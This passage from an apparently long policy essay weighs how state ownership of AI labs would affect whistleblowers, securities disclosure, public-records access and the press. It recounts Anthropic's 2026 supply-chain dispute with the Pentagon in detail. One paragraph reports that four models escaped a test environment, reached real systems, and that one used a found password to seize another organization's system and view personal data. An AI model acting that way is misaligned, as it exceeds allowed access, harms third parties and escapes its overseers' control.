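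Civil servants outside the intelligence agencies have broader rights, in some ways better than those of private lab staff. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act already protects warnings of a substantial and specific danger, and Grassley's bill would extend this protection to AI companies. The Act can also protect someone who goes to the press. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that his agency planned to stop putting marshals on some long flights despite a warning of hijackings. The agency abandoned the plan within a day, but fired MacLean in 2006 after discovering that he was the source. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the law did not exclude his disclosure from protection.

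| Employee | Protected reports | Going to the press |
|---|---|---|
| Private lab employee in California | Lawbreaking; for some safety staff, catastrophic risks | No specific protection |
| Lab employee on a Pentagon contract | Lawbreaking, abuse of authority and serious public dangers connected with the contract, reported to officials or a manager | No specific protection |
| Federal civil servant outside intelligence | Lawbreaking, abuse of authority and serious public dangers | Protected unless a statute or a secrecy order forbids the disclosure |
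| Intelligence agency employee | Reports to an inspector general, superiors or, by set steps, Congress | No protection, and possibly a crime if the information is classified |

An unclassified public laboratory could give researchers stronger rights to speak than they have at OpenAI or xAI, so state ownership alone would not silence a lab's staff. But advocates of a takeover have in mind a project that would work on weapons and intelligence, so most of what its staff would want to warn about would probably be classified.

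### Government insiders who exposed abuse

State employees have exposed serious abuses despite these obstacles. In the 1960s Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, learned that it was withholding treatment from hundreds of Black men with syphilis near Tuskegee, Alabama, to study the course of the disease. He complained internally in 1966 and 1968, but the study continued. After leaving the service, he gave the story to a reporter. The Associated Press published it in July 1972, and the government ended the 40-year study within months.

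The official route to Congress has also worked against a president. In August 2019 a CIA officer reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general judged the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence consulted the Justice Department and withheld it. The inspector general then told the committees that it existed, and Congress obtained it in September. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him. Trump fired the inspector general the following April.

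Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, gave reporters documents in 2013 showing that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. A secret court had approved the program and Congress's intelligence committees knew about it, so an inspector general might have told Snowden that nothing was wrong. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorized the program, and Congress ended it. The government charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since. Frances Haugen copied thousands of pages of internal Facebook documents in 2021, gave them to regulators and the press, testified to the Senate and faced no charges.

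Haugen's documents contained little that a foreign spy agency would want, and Snowden took far more than he needed to expose the phone program, but the comparison still suggests that a private lab's whistleblower can expect milder treatment, at least while the lab has few government secrets. As labs do more classified work, their staff will face the same penalties as Snowden, even if the labs remain private.

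### When AI does the research

Employees have power over a lab only as long as it needs them. Suppose 900 of a lab's 1,000 researchers walk out. The lab loses about 90 percent of its output if people do all the research, but only about 18 percent if AI systems do four-fifths of the work and carry on as before. A threat like the one that brought Altman back would then be much easier to ignore.

Employees' power may not decline smoothly as AI takes over their work. If AI does nearly everything but the lab still can't train a model without 20 particular engineers, those engineers could stop the lab by themselves. Partial automation could give a few people more power than they have now, while everyone else loses theirs. But a lab's leaders would find it easier to choose 20 loyal people than 1,000, and easier to buy their loyalty.

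Automation also leaves fewer people who might notice and report a secret loyalty. Leaders could use AI to search staff messages for likely leakers. Developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal work or report it, but whoever controlled the training could later remove that behavior.

All of this applies equally to private labs and state projects. Competition may even lead private labs to replace employees sooner, because a lab that keeps people in jobs that AI can do will fall behind one that doesn't. A state project with no domestic rivals could keep more people involved, but only if its leaders wanted employees who could refuse them.

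Pacing the Frontier reports that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Its signatories asked for time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight. That time would also prolong their own ability to object, which will shrink as the automation proceeds.

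## What investors and reporters can find out

Some information comes out without staff taking the personal risk of leaking or issuing warnings, because the law requires organizations to publish it or hand it over. Securities law does this for companies that sell shares to the public, and public-records law does it for government agencies. A full state takeover would move a lab from disclosure under securities law to disclosure under public-records law.

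### What a company must tell investors

Before selling shares to the public, an American company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part is the prospectus, which describes the company's finances, owners, risks and significant lawsuits. After listing, the company files audited accounts every year, unaudited ones every quarter, and a notice within four business days of certain major events. Whether it must disclose a fact often depends on whether the fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would be likely to consider it important.

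Investors who lose money can recover damages for false statements in a company's registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The company's directors and the banks selling the shares may also owe damages unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. This gives people who didn't build the AI a financial reason to question the company's account of it.

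For later statements, investors who sue for fraud generally have to prove that the company lied knowingly or recklessly. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that investors can sue over an omission under the main antifraud rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A company can also mislead by describing something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle an SEC complaint that it had told investors someone might misuse its users' data when it knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica already had.

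Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to watch for a serious danger. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a judge let such a suit proceed, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. Boeing's directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to the company. These suits usually come after the harm has happened, and they cover only the company's losses.

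### What Anthropic's filing revealed

Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had given the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement. The statement became public on October 26, and the company added its third-quarter results on November 2. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), it then raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had ever raised by going public.

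Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reported that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of almost $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of computing power bought under expensive short-term contracts and a $2 billion charge for matching donations. Its net loss for the first nine months of the year was $104 billion. But $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

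Anthropic also disclosed that it had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $121 billion of this will go to the cloud business of Google, Anthropic's competitor and part-owner, so readers could see for the first time how much one leading lab depends on another.

Anthropic also disclosed safety information in its IPO filing. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) describes an error during cybersecurity testing that left a test environment connected to the internet. Four models got out and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One found a stored password, used it to take control of another organization's system, and viewed somebody's personal data. Anthropic had not made these incidents public before. It said it had notified everyone affected and found no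 sign that the models were trying to evade human oversight. It also disclosed that it had delayed training its next base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft, and that the Federal Trade Commission had demanded documents about consumer protection, privacy and product safety.

The November version added a warning that AI might very soon speed up the company's research enough to meet the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in the company's safety policy. Public benchmarks of released models can't show this. The warning should be more useful than the financial accounts to anyone worried that one lab will automate its research and pull far ahead.

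Securities law can also expose what the government is doing to a company. Anthropic told investors that its position on AI safety might bring it "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The political risks it described also included its dispute with the Pentagon and possible nationalization (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An agency under the same pressure from the White House would have no investors, so securities law would not require it to disclose that pressure.

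But there are large gaps in what investors learn. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) reports that nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages were about risk, and that companies going public commonly disclose many risks. A long list protects the company from lawsuits, but it doesn't tell readers which dangers are likely. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus covers harm to other people only when it might also hurt Anthropic, and wants the company to publish a second document about the risks to everyone else.

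A surveillance contract could easily be too small to matter to investors. In 2025 Anthropic signed a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, or about 1 percent of what it now earns in a quarter. SEC rules also forbid a company to describe the classified details of a project in its filings. So securities disclosure works best for losses, debts and accidents, and worst for secret work that a lab and the government both want to do.

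### Caution or growth

A lab's investors have some reason to favor caution, since they lose money if it causes a disaster, but their losses are limited to the value of their shares. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion can make an extra $20 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, far more than the gain, so the release is bad for society. But the shareholders' expected loss is only 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so they come out $10 billion ahead on average. Insurance would help if insurers charged the lab for the full risk, but Anthropic warned in its filing that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

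Anthropic's spending commitments also push it toward growth. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months, and four quarters like the third would bring in only about $68 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It therefore won't run out of money soon, but it can't meet its commitments for long without selling much more. Anthropic told investors that more pauses like the one before its latest training run could delay revenue and let rivals get ahead.

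SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* says that if OpenAI released a stronger model first, investors might complain that Anthropic was slow and too safe. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the company was already writing for such investors when it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He thinks Anthropic's main plan is for AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails.

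Anthropic's shareholders can't easily force it to do anything, though. The founders hold a special class of shares that Mowshowitz expects to keep them in charge indefinitely. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the company warned that voting shareholders might struggle to replace its directors and managers. This protects the founders from investors who want more caution as well as those who want more growth.

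Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' interests against a stated mission. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives that mission as the responsible development of advanced AI. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A fairly small fund could own enough shares to sue. But courts have said little about what the balance requires, so the rule mostly protects directors who already want to be careful.

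In 2019 some Amazon shareholders tried to stop the company from selling its facial-recognition software to governments. Their proposal got about 2 percent of the vote, and a milder one for an independent study got about 28 percent. Amazon stopped selling the software to the police a year later, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. The case suggests that investors will sometimes ask for information about government surveillance but rarely vote to give up the business.

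### When the government owns shares

In August 2025, the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, paid for with $8.9 billion in grants it had awarded the company but not yet handed over. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A shareholder that has promised to support management is hardly a check on it, and its votes with the board make it harder for other investors to outvote the board.

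Two weeks before the deal, President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign over his business ties to China. The executive kept his job, and Trump praised him when announcing the government's 10 percent stake. The president's influence over Intel evidently came more from public office than from the shares, since an ordinary investor with the same stake can't impose tariffs or withhold export licenses.

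Partial state ownership left Intel's public disclosure largely intact. Intel was still a listed company, so it had to file the terms of the government's stake, and the public learned them that way. It also warned investors that the stake might hurt its sales abroad, which brought in about three-quarters of its revenue, and that the government's other powers might stop it from making deals that would benefit shareholders.

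Shareholders keep less of their right to sue. They can sue a private controlling owner for enriching itself at their expense, but they can sue the government only where it has consented. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock argued in 2011 that this immunity displaces much of the law that normally protects minority shareholders. For example, the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, and from 2012 it claimed nearly all of their profits. In 2021 the Supreme Court rejected the shareholders' claim that the government had exceeded its powers, because the rescue law let it put the public's interests ahead of the companies'. But a jury later awarded some shareholders $612 million for breach of contract.

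A government that owned shares in every lab might tolerate a risky release for the same reason other investors would. It could also use its influence to get terms for military use that the other investors had no interest in.

Under full state ownership, a lab has no outside investors who could receive its reports or sue it. The main law on reporting by listed companies doesn't apply to government departments unless Congress says so. Congress has applied it to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company that sells bonds to the public and files annual and quarterly reports as listed companies do. Congress could require the same of a state lab, but those reports would have to leave out classified information too.

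### Public records

The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 lets anyone request a federal agency's records. The agency must release them unless they fall under one of nine exemptions, and the requester can sue if it refuses. The agency is supposed to decide within 20 working days, but requests often take months or years.

No comparable law lets a reporter demand records from a private company. Reporters rely on securities filings, employees, building permits and lawsuits. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, for example, made public years of email among its founders. Reporters can also ask an agency for its correspondence with a lab, but confidential business information is exempt. In 2019 the Supreme Court made that exemption easier to use by deciding that a company didn't need to show disclosure would cause it substantial harm.

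State ownership could make a lab more open, because the Freedom of Information Act covers corporations that the government controls as well as ordinary agencies. A reporter could ask a state lab for its safety tests, its contracts and managers' messages about a risky release, whereas OpenAI can ignore such a request.

However, the law doesn't cover all the records of organizations the government controls. While Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were under government control, the campaign group Judicial Watch asked for records of the two companies' political donations. A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that the group had no right to the records, because the supervising agency had never read or used them. A government could try to direct an AI lab under a similar arrangement and keep the lab's records private.

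### Classification

The Freedom of Information Act's first exemption covers classified information. Under the executive order that governs most classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. A private lab's independent research normally doesn't meet that condition. After a takeover, the research would meet it, so reporters could request a safety test under the Act, but officials could also classify the test.

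The executive order on classification forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. But the executive decides what to classify, and judges usually defer to it on the harm that disclosure might do. An agency can also refuse to say whether it has any records if the answer would itself reveal a secret.

Requests for government records sometimes succeed even in national-security cases. In 2014, after *The New York Times* and the American Civil Liberties Union sued, an appeals court ordered the government to release much of a secret memo that justified killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American who had joined al-Qaeda. The government lost largely because officials had already defended the killing in public and released a summary of their reasoning. If they had stayed silent, the memo would probably still be secret. Even so, it came out almost three years after al-Awlaki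 was killed.

The rules for nuclear weapons are stricter. The Atomic Energy Act makes almost all information about designing, making or using them "restricted data" unless the government has declassified it. The Act covers such information even if a private person works it out from public sources, which is why people call it "born secret."

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and pieced the design together from public sources, factory visits and interviews. In *United States v. Progressive* the government argued that the article contained restricted data, and a federal judge blocked its publication in March. The judge thought the article might help another country get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he accepted that it wasn't a do-it-yourself guide to building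 one. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by another amateur researcher with much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article in November. No higher court decided whether the injunction was constitutional.

Secrecy failed in that case because several people had worked out the same thing, and an injunction against one publisher didn't bind the rest. Information about frontier AI would spread similarly while several labs were making the same discoveries, but it would spread less if one project made them all.

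AI has no "born secret" rule like the one in the Atomic Energy Act, which classifies nuclear weapons information from the moment it is created. Congress could pass one without nationalizing the labs, and it would bind private labs and the reporters who cover them. Private ownership makes secrecy harder to impose, but if AI became as important to weapons as nuclear physics, the labs could come under a similar law whoever owned them.

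| The lab | What investors' filings show | What a records request can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Private company without public shares | Usually nothing public | Only what agencies hold about it |
| Listed company | Finances, major risks, lawsuits and investigations | Only what agencies hold about it |
| Listed company with a small state stake | The same, and the terms of the stake | The same, and agencies' papers on the stake |
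| Agency doing open research | Nothing, unless Congress requires it | Most records, with delays and exemptions |
| Agency doing classified work | Nothing, or an edited version | Very little |

### The press and the bomb

During the Second World War, the government kept the atomic bomb out of the news mostly through voluntary censorship. The Office of Censorship ran a voluntary code for newspapers and radio stations, and in June 1943 it asked them not to mention atomic energy, uranium and several related subjects. It put these in a longer list to make the real topic less obvious. Nearly all the newspapers and stations complied.

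Wartime secrecy around the Manhattan Project slipped a few times. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* described a secret city near Santa Fe where Oppenheimer, whom it called a "second Einstein," was directing mysterious research. General Groves looked into having the reporter drafted and sent to the Pacific, but found that he was in his sixties. The censors persuaded other papers not to repeat the story. Most voters learned of the project, which had cost about $2 billion, when the White House announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

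The official account then came largely from one reporter. The War Department had hired William Laurence of *The New York Times* to write its press releases while he remained on the paper's staff. He saw the first atomic test and flew on the mission to Nagasaki. In September 1945 the Australian reporter Wilfred Burchett, who had gone to Hiroshima without permission, described people dying of radiation there. A few days later, Laurence reported officials' denials that radiation was killing people in the city.

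The case shows how press scrutiny weakens when one organization has all the information about a technology and decides who may see it. No rival laboratory in the country could give reporters a different account. Editors also had good reasons to cooperate during a world war, and few today would do so as readily.

### Reporters at the Pentagon

In October 2025 the Pentagon told reporters that they could lose their credentials for soliciting information that officials had not approved for release, even if it wasn't classified. Nearly all major news organizations, including Fox News, gave up their badges rather than accept the policy. *The New York Times* sued in December, and in March 2026 a federal judge struck down key parts of the policy. The Pentagon then issued new rules requiring reporters to have an official escort inside the building.

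The lower court ruled against the escort requirement too, but on July 16 an appeals court voted 2–1 to let the Pentagon keep it (CBS News, *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters*, 2026). The newspaper called the decision interim and said that the court had expedited the appeal (Singh, *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists*, 2026). Losing their badges made reporters' work harder but didn't end it. In November 2025, for instance, *The Washington Post* revealed that the military had carried out a second strike that killed survivors of an attack on a boat in the Caribbean.

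A company can legally treat reporters worse than this. The First Amendment restricts only the government, so the *Times* could challenge the Pentagon in court, but it couldn't sue OpenAI for refusing to let its reporters into the building. The government has much stronger powers than a company against reporters who find things out anyway. A lab that wants a reporter's notes has to ask a court for them. In January 2026, FBI agents searched a *Washington Post* reporter's home and seized her devices while investigating a contractor accused of keeping classified documents.

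### How little the labs publish

Private labs are not very open, so a takeover would end less voluntary disclosure than one might expect. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose where their training data came from and how people use their models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports an average score of about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

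Part of that fall comes from harder questions and a different set of companies. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers set stricter standards for several indicators and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of the 13 companies submitted reports on themselves. The researchers had to prepare the other six, including Anthropic's. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than the leading labs do, although IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model.

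Since January 2026, California's SB 53, which also protects some AI whistleblowers, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report on their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. California requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and New York will require them to do so within 72 hours.

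California exempts those incident reports from its public-records law, and lets developers remove trade secrets and national-security information from what they publish. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) criticizes both voluntary commitments and recent laws for focusing increasingly on disclosure that the public can't see. Even if regulators learn enough to act, reporters can't check whether they did.

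Securities law probably revealed more about the four Anthropic models that escaped their test environment than California's AI law would have. California requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was physically hurt. A developer that makes a false statement about catastrophic risk can owe California up to $1 million per violation, while investors misled by a prospectus can sue for as much as they paid for their shares, and Anthropic sold $81.3 billion worth.

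## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon in 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the company listed among its risks for investors, began over two restrictions in a contract. It soon involved the company's staff, customers, investors and rivals, as well as two federal courts. It is the most informative case of how private checks work when a lab refuses what the government wants.

### From a contract to a ban

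American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Throughout, it prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

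Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use, so it relied on officials to comply.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already trading emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

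Amodei defended Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance on different grounds. He thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to run weapons by itself. He objected to mass surveillance partly because, he said, the law wasn't written with AI in mind. For example, the government can buy Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant. Officials could never read enough of these records to follow everyone, but AI might. If such tracking is legal, a promise to obey the law doesn't prevent it. Two civil-liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (2026), later supported Anthropic in court.

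On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities." He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of military contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions, which implied that the Pentagon could not do without a company he was also threatening to label a danger to national security.

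Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had already offered to help it switch suppliers. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred every company that did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic." OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that evening.

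Anthropic received formal notice of the label on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording but said the agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a social-credit system. It planned to run its models only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, to keep control of its safety software, and to keep OpenAI employees with security clearances involved. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff that later leaked.

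Critics noticed that the published limits mostly referred to existing laws and Pentagon policies, which could permit the surveillance that worried Anthropic. On March 2 Altman said OpenAI and the Pentagon would add a clause against intentionally using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. He also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, couldn't use the service without a further change to the contract. Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed and that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy."

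This is a clear case of substitution, but the Pentagon's new supplier also set limits. After a few days of public criticism, OpenAI amended its terms to be closer to the ones Anthropic had asked for. It's unclear how much the amended terms restrain the Pentagon, because the word "intentionally" may leave room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental, and outsiders can't check what happens on classified systems. Outsiders couldn't have checked compliance with Anthropic's terms there either.

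Replacing Claude also took longer than signing a new supplier. OpenAI signed within hours, but the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, which its contractors had built into their products. A refusal can therefore cause some delay even when a rival is willing to step in immediately.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Hegseth said the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." If every supplier of software, satellites and computing power added its own rules, officers would have to follow a patchwork of policies that no legislature had approved.

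Michael also raised a practical worry. He said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing a missile attack may not have time for a phone call. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts press reports that the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that the contractor was Palantir. Anthropic said the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

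The argument about democratic authority is good, and Amodei accepted much of it. But it is mainly a reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which everyone agreed it could do. It doesn't justify barring a military contractor from using Claude for unrelated civilian work.

The argument also applies better to one restriction than to the other. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was partly the kind of warning manufacturers often give about what their products aren't fit for, and Anthropic probably knew more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails. Its limit on surveillance was a political judgment about what the government should be allowed to do, which Anthropic had no special authority to make.

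"Lawful" can mean little more than what the executive's lawyers have approved, especially when a program is secret, as the NSA's collection of phone records was. A supplier that promises to allow every lawful use will usually have to accept the government's view of what is lawful.

The dispute wasn't about a planned operation. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. So nobody can show that Anthropic's refusal prevented any surveillance or autonomous weapon attack.

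### Two labels under two laws

Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes, and the company had to challenge the labels in different courts. On March 9 it sued in a federal trial court in San Francisco over the label under Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010. The suit also challenged Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The other label came under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company has 60 days after receiving notice under that law to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

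| | Section 3252 | 2018 supply-chain law |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national-security system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by 2–1 |
| Did officials retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |

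Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, found only one earlier publicly reported use of either statute. It acknowledged that Claude raised some real questions about a supplier's reliability, but argued that Hegseth had gone beyond what the laws allowed.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin blocked the Section 3252 label and the wider bans on March 26, seventeen days after Anthropic sued. On August 27 she ruled for the company on most of its claims. The government may choose its suppliers, but the First Amendment bars it from punishing a company for criticizing it. Much of the case therefore depended on whether officials were reacting to Anthropic's public statements or only to its refusal to sign.

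Lin found that the statements had played a substantial part. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon praised its work and gave it high-level clearances. Nobody in the record had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael then wrote in the memo justifying the label that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Trump and Hegseth had also attacked the company's ideology in the posts announcing the punishment.

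The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this, pointing out that Michael was still negotiating after the formal decision, apparently in the hope of a deal. Government lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever contract it signed. If so, accepting the clause wouldn't have removed the risk they cited.

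Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during an operation. But the company gave undisputed evidence that it can't reach a model once the military has installed it. The model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. By the summer the government no longer defended the claim about interference during an operation, and relied instead on the possibility of hidden flaws in a new version and on its loss of trust in the company.

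The judge also found that officials had broken procedural rules. They gave Anthropic no chance to respond before imposing the ban, and the record doesn't show what milder measures they considered. But she ruled for the government on Anthropic's separate argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude.

Her ruling against Hegseth's order to contractors may have mattered most to Anthropic's survival. Anthropic depends on large cloud companies for its computing power, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military. Read literally, the order would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Government lawyers had taken a narrower position in court, but only because Anthropic had sued. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law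 firm's note, reports that the lawyers said the directives wouldn't stop contractors from using Claude on work for other customers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The judges in Washington were more willing to defer to the Pentagon. On April 8 they refused to suspend the label imposed under the 2018 law while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the May arguments, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

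Katsas and Rao upheld the label on September 25. They held that the 2018 law covers any person who may manipulate how a product works so that it fails to perform. Bot Mutiny quotes Katsas's opinion that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use an old version forever. The majority therefore considered it irrelevant that Anthropic couldn't turn Claude off remotely.

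Suppose Anthropic trains its next model to be very cautious about weapons, and the model refuses a lawful request during a battle. On the majority's reading, Anthropic would have denied the military a function it needed, even though it had acted openly and for a decent reason. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as calling it "deeply sobering" that overly constrained models could shut down and cause important operations to fail.

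Katsas and Rao also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. They agreed that the Constitution protects the company's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. They held that the Pentagon's failure to give advance notice did no harm, because Anthropic later got to respond and Hegseth rejected its arguments in June.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only deliberate, deceptive subversion, because the statute lists it alongside terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function." She didn't think Congress intended the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking the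 label.

Henderson's warning is hard to dismiss, because every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI kept control of its safety software under its Pentagon agreement. The majority's reading could therefore cover any of these labs if the secretary decided that its models' refusals were dangerous. The law requires officials to consider less intrusive measures first, but the majority let Hegseth cut off Claude without examining each way contractors used it.

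The two rulings conflict more on the facts than on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But it concluded that the officials had acted because of a contract term, while Lin concluded that the same officials, in the same week, were also punishing speech.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. Anthropic also argued that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's ruling. Writing on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed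 rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court hadn't announced a decision by then, and the label remains in force.

### Staff, customers, investors and rivals

Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, even though their employers could take some of its business if it lost the case. In California, 38 people from major AI companies told Lin that the ban would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March over its Pentagon agreement, but OpenAI kept the contract. Staff protest may have contributed to the new surveillance clause, but so did criticism from users and the press, and nobody can separate their effects.

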